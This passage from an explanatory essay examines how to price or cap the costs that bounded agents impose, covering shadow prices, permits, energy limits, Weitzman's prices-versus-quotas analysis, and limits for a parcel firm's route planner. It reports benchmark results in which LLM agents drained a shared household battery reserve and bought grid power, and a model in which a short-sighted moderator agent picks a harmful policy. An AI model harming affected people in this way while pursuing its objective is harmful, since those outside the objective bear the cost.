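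Icard points out that requiring modellers to use one fixed conversion rate for every program also leaves them little freedom to invent costs afterwards that make any behaviour look rational.

This is a good argument for consistency, but it doesn't show which price is right. It also treats a minute in the upper village as equal to a minute in the lower, even though one group of people loses the ten minutes and another gains the fifty.

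### A shadow price is not a measure of harm

The shadow price of an agent's budget is what one more unit would be worth to the agent, and it doesn't measure the harm that using the unit does to others. If the firm allows its vans 50 litres of diesel and they need only 40, the shadow price of diesel is zero. Before Christmas, when they need more than 50, it may be £3 a litre. The exhaust from a litre does the same harm in both cases.

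A limit that covers everybody doesn't necessarily fix this. In the five-farm example, each unit anyone pumps adds £1 to the cost of pumping every unit. Suppose an authority issues a fixed number of pumping permits and lets the farms trade them. Any permit a farm buys comes from another farm, so trading doesn't change the water level, and a permit is worth £12 minus the total number of units pumped. But issuing one more permit makes every unit more expensive to pump.

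| Permits issued | Price of a permit | Harm from issuing one more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | £9 | £3 |
| 6 | £6 | £6 |
| 9 | £3 | £9 |

The middle figure is higher than the £4.80 charge that restored the optimum before because it includes the harm to all five farms, including the one that uses the extra permit.

As the authority issues more permits, their price falls and the harm from pumping rises. The two are equal only at 6 units, the social optimum. An authority that has issued 9 permits would be wrong to conclude from the £3 price that pumping does little harm, because the price is low as a result of allowing more pumping, which increases the harm. The price measures how scarce the authority has made the permits, so it measures harm only if the authority already knew the right total.

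### Minutes, bits and joules

In Icard's terms, the "cost-theoretic" approach to assessing a limited agent penalizes its resource use, while the "panoramic" approach caps it. Under the panoramic approach, two programs that stay within the cap and perform equally well get the same score, even if one uses a hundredth of the resources the other does.

In one of his examples of the panoramic approach, the same neurons help a person recognise both words and colours. Sharing them speeds up learning but makes it hard to do both tasks at once. A modeller who includes both tasks doesn't need a separate price for the neurons, because the model already includes how using them for one task worsens performance on the other. ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells, is used in too many processes to model them all, so it needs a price.

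A single rate can convert a measured quantity into a cost only if the two are proportional. Suppose a delivery firm can choose between a route search that takes two minutes on eight processors and another that takes six minutes on one. The second takes three times as long, but it uses 6 processor-minutes and the first uses 16. Elapsed time matters to the firm because its vans wait during the search, and processor-minutes matter to the server's other customers. One rate can't convert either measure into both costs, so the firm needs to measure both quantities and convert each at its own rate before adding the results.

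The charge for departing from a default, which Ortega and Braun based on information theory, can look like a measure of energy because physics does connect information with work. Icard gives the standard thought experiment. A box contains a single atom, and someone squeezes it to half its volume at constant temperature. This takes work of at least

*kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. Afterwards the atom's position is uncertain by one bit less. At room temperature, the work is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists call this Landauer's limit, after Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release at least this much heat.

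Icard says that any real brain or computer will use more energy than Landauer's limit. Suppose a chatbot writes 400 tokens and picks each from 100,000 equally likely ones. Those choices amount to about 6,600 bits, which would take 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules at the limit. By Google's figures, its AI chips use about 500 joules on a median text prompt, more than 10¹⁹ times as much. Google hasn't published the length of the median answer, but no plausible length would close the gap. The difference is this large because real chips use far more than the limit for each operation and perform an enormous number of operations for each word.

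The charge doesn't depend on how long a program computes, so it can't rank programs by the energy they use. If the gap were always the same, its size wouldn't matter, because the charge would still rank programs correctly.

Reasoning tokens are a better guide to energy use, but not a reliable one. *AgentDecarbonizer* estimates that an agent that reads 100,000 new tokens and writes 1,000 uses about 189 Wh, while one that reads 5,000 and writes 2,000 uses about 30 Wh. A charge on written tokens would be twice as high for the second agent, even though it uses about a sixth of the energy.

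### Adding up losses

Even costs in the same unit don't always belong in one sum. In the experiment with four households and a shared reserve, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured three kinds of damage, all in kilowatt-hours. Two are the electricity the households had to buy from the grid and the storage capacity the reserve had lost by the end. The third, deep discharge, is the total, over all nights, of how far the reserve ended below the level at which it starts to deteriorate. The table gives averages for the scarcest of the main conditions, with low reasoning effort.

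| Model | Grid electricity | Deep discharge | Lost capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 16.8 | 116.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 39.7 | 148.1 | 6.9 |
| Grok-4.3 | 28.4 | 201.7 | 7.2 |

They kept the three apart because combining them "would impose arbitrary weights and could conceal trade-offs". GPT did least damage on every measure, so it comes out best whatever the weights. The order of the other two depends on them. If every kilowatt-hour counts equally, Grok did more damage than Gemini, but if a kilowatt-hour from the grid counts more than about 4.8 times as much as the others, Gemini did more. (With ten runs each, the difference in grid electricity between these two could also be partly chance.)

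Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a single score for their benchmarks. They had little choice, since a program can't search for the best policy without a way to rank any two policies. Describing what happened doesn't require such a ranking, so it makes sense to report each cost separately even when an agent has to act on a total.

In that experiment, the households that drained the reserve also bore the losses. A total leaves out more when the losses fall on somebody else. Suppose that driving across a field saves the firm £30 and costs the farmer £25. The total gain is £5, so a planner that counts both sides equally will cross the field. If the firm pays the farmer £27, both are better off. If it pays nothing, the farmer is £25 worse off. The planner's score is £5 whether or not the firm pays the farmer.

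Using money as the common unit causes a further problem if the prices come from what people would pay. Suppose commuters on one road would pay £1 to avoid a minute's delay and pensioners on another would pay 20p. The planner will delay the pensioners for four minutes to spare the commuters one. The designer can instead use the same price for everybody's minute, which many people would think fairer, but measurement can't settle whether she should.

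### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quotas

An economist might accept all this and still want a price for each kind of harm. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) tests that preference by comparing charges with quotas. An authority has to choose one or the other and keep it for a while. If it knows all the costs and benefits, it can find a quota that produces the same result as any charge. The two differ when the authority is unsure what it will cost people to cut back.

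Suppose an authority has to control how much water farms take from a river before anyone knows this year's crop prices. If the farms take *x* units in total, the next unit is worth £(24 − *x*) to them when crop prices are high and £(16 − *x*) when they are low. High and low prices are equally likely. When the farms take 10 units in total, one more unit does £10 of harm downstream.

On average, 10 units is the right amount, and the authority can either cap use at 10 or charge £10 a unit. The farms take 10 units under the cap whatever crop prices are, but under the charge they take 14 when prices are high and 6 when prices are low. Ideally, use would rise and fall with crop prices, but by how much depends on how quickly the harm grows.

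| Each extra unit raises the harm per unit by | Best use, low or high crop prices | Average loss with the cap | Average loss with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25p | 6.8 or 13.2 | £6.40 | £0.40 |
| £1 | 8 or 12 | £4.00 | £4.00 |
| £4 | 9.2 or 10.8 | £1.60 | £25.60 |

The losses are relative to the best possible use. When the harm grows slowly, the charge is nearly perfect, because £10 is about right at any level of use. When it grows quickly, use varies much too widely under the charge.

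Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a price over a quota is

Δ = σ² (*C*″ + *B*″) / 2(*C*″)²

Here σ² is the variance of the marginal cost of cutting back, and *C*″ is how fast that marginal cost rises as people cut back further. *B*″ is negative because the marginal benefit of cutting back falls, and its size is how fast it falls. In the example, σ² is 16 and *C*″ is 1. In the first row *B*″ is −0.25, so Δ is £6, the difference between the two losses. In the last row *B*″ is −4 and Δ is −£24. A quota does better whenever the marginal benefit falls faster than the marginal cost rises. The formula is exact for curves like these and otherwise an approximation near the best level of use.

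The benefit curve bends most sharply near a threshold. Weitzman's examples include the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would be a poor way to organize the rescue, because too few aircraft might come.

Climate change is close to the opposite case. Weitzman (2018) explains in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that the damage comes from the stock of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and that five or ten years of emissions are a tiny fraction of that stock. One more ton therefore does about as much harm as the last, which strongly favours a tax.

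The same computation can require both a cap and a price. When a crawler visits a small website, the site may cope with a thousand requests a minute and fail at eleven hundred, so its operator needs a cap on requests. The carbon from the crawler's electricity needs a price. A single charge covering both would remove the cap that keeps the website from failing.

Uncertainty about the harm favours neither a price nor a quota if it is unrelated to the cost of cutting back. Often the two are related. In a drought, farms want more water just when taking it does the most damage, which by Weitzman's analysis strengthens the case for a quota. Having many independent users strengthens the case for a price, because under a price those who can cut back cheaply do most of the cutting. Trading permits under a fixed total also leads those users to do most of the cutting.

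A quota isn't always the better choice for a resource that can collapse, either. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report Weitzman's later result that, in fisheries, taxes do better than quotas when the authority is unsure how many young fish there will be. With a tax, the authority can choose how many fish are left in the sea, while a fixed catch may take too many in a year with few young fish.

The authority can also use both instruments. In the last row of the table, a charge of £6.80 with a cap of 10.8 units produces the best level of use in both cases. The charge holds use to 9.2 units when crop prices are low, and the cap holds it to 10.8 when they are high. This combination works perfectly only because the example has just two possibilities, but Weitzman notes that a well-chosen combination does better than either instrument alone.

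### One price, several limits or a ranking

A designer who has to control several kinds of harm faces a similar choice. Suppose the planner can choose between three rounds, and the firm prices each minute of village delay at 20p and each van passing the school at opening time at £5.

| Round | Firm's own cost | Village delay | Vans passing the school | Total at those prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
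| A | £90 | 150 minutes | 0 | £120 |
| B | £100 | 40 minutes | 2 | £118 |
| C | £130 | 40 minutes | 0 | £138 |

Using a single total for all the costs, the planner chooses round B. If the firm instead allows no vans past the school and at most 60 minutes of delay, only round C qualifies.

Now suppose roadworks rule out round C. Neither remaining round meets both limits, so the planner has no answer. A ranking lets it choose a round anyway, and if the school comes first, it takes round A and breaks the limit on delay. If it uses the price instead, it still takes round B, as it would at any price up to £6 a van.

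A limit implies a price. Choosing round C over round B costs the firm £30 and keeps two vans away from the school, which comes to £15 a van. Someone who wants a single number can fairly say that the firm should admit this figure and defend it. But the implied price changes from day to day. If the only way to avoid the school cost £200, the limit would still keep vans away, as parents may want, but the price of £5 would not.

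They may not want a limit like this for delay. With a limit of 60 minutes, the planner treats delays of 5 and 59 minutes as equally good, but will spend any amount to avoid the 61st minute. A strict ranking with no thresholds is worse. If the planner always minimised the number of vans passing the school before considering anything else, it would accept unlimited delay in the village to remove one van.

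Letting the planner trade one limit against another, perhaps one extra van past the school for every 25 minutes less delay, would soften the limits but bring back a fixed exchange rate. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that separate fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes, even if the trading rate reflects the expected benefits. When the benefits are independent, tradable limits are never the best of the three instruments it compares. The benefits look independent here, since less delay in the village does nothing for a child crossing the road outside the school.

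This firm should probably set a hard limit on how many vans it sends past the school, rank that limit above everything else, and put a price on delay below it. Harms that behave differently would need a different arrangement, so someone has to find out how they behave.

### Do limits excuse an agent?

Keeping track of several harms takes computation, and a limited agent may have to leave some out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, model the problem with two quantities. Breadth, *b*, counts the people or groups the agent represents and the links between them. Depth, *H*, is how many steps ahead it follows the consequences. In their simplest model the agent needs

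α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ ≤ *B*

where *B* is its budget and the other letters are constants. If α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 60, an agent with a breadth of 5 can look eleven steps ahead, and one with a breadth of 20 can look only two.

The example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects them. A moderator can penalise only the extremists, or the connecting user as well. Penalties reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment, which spreads. The table gives the value of each policy, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

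| Steps ahead | Penalise extremists | Penalise the connecting user too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks two steps ahead chooses the harsher policy and ends up 0.32 worse off in the long run. One that looks far ahead but groups the connecting user with the extremists does equally badly, because it can't treat that user differently from them.

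Kanwal and colleagues call this shortfall moral regret. They say limits help explain such failures but do not excuse them, and they recommend comparing agents with the same budget. They also warn against reducing moral competence to a single score. Yet their measure of regret depends on one welfare function that adds up everyone's gains and losses, so they assume the losses can be compared.

*The responsibility of bounded agents* proposes to develop a moral code that varies with an agent's computational architecture. Such a code would rest on the familiar idea that nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do, and it might also help with judging people whose self-control is impaired. The paper sets out the problem but doesn't offer a verdict.

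That principle excuses less than it seems to. If the moderator could have taken ten steps and took two, its whole shortfall was avoidable. If it could take only two, it did the best it could, but somebody chose to give it that budget and that job. A simple rule might also have prevented the harm with little computation. For example, the parcel firm's planner may be unable to simulate a village's traffic before eight o'clock, but it can easily obey a limit of ten vans.

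Agents often harm others for reasons unrelated to their own limits. The five pump controllers overused the groundwater because their objective left out the harm to the other farms, so whoever wrote the objective is responsible.

A good excuse removes blame but doesn't change who bears the cost. If a van ruts a field because no planner of that size could have foreseen the soft ground, the farmer still has to pay £25 for the repair, while the firm keeps the £30 it saved.
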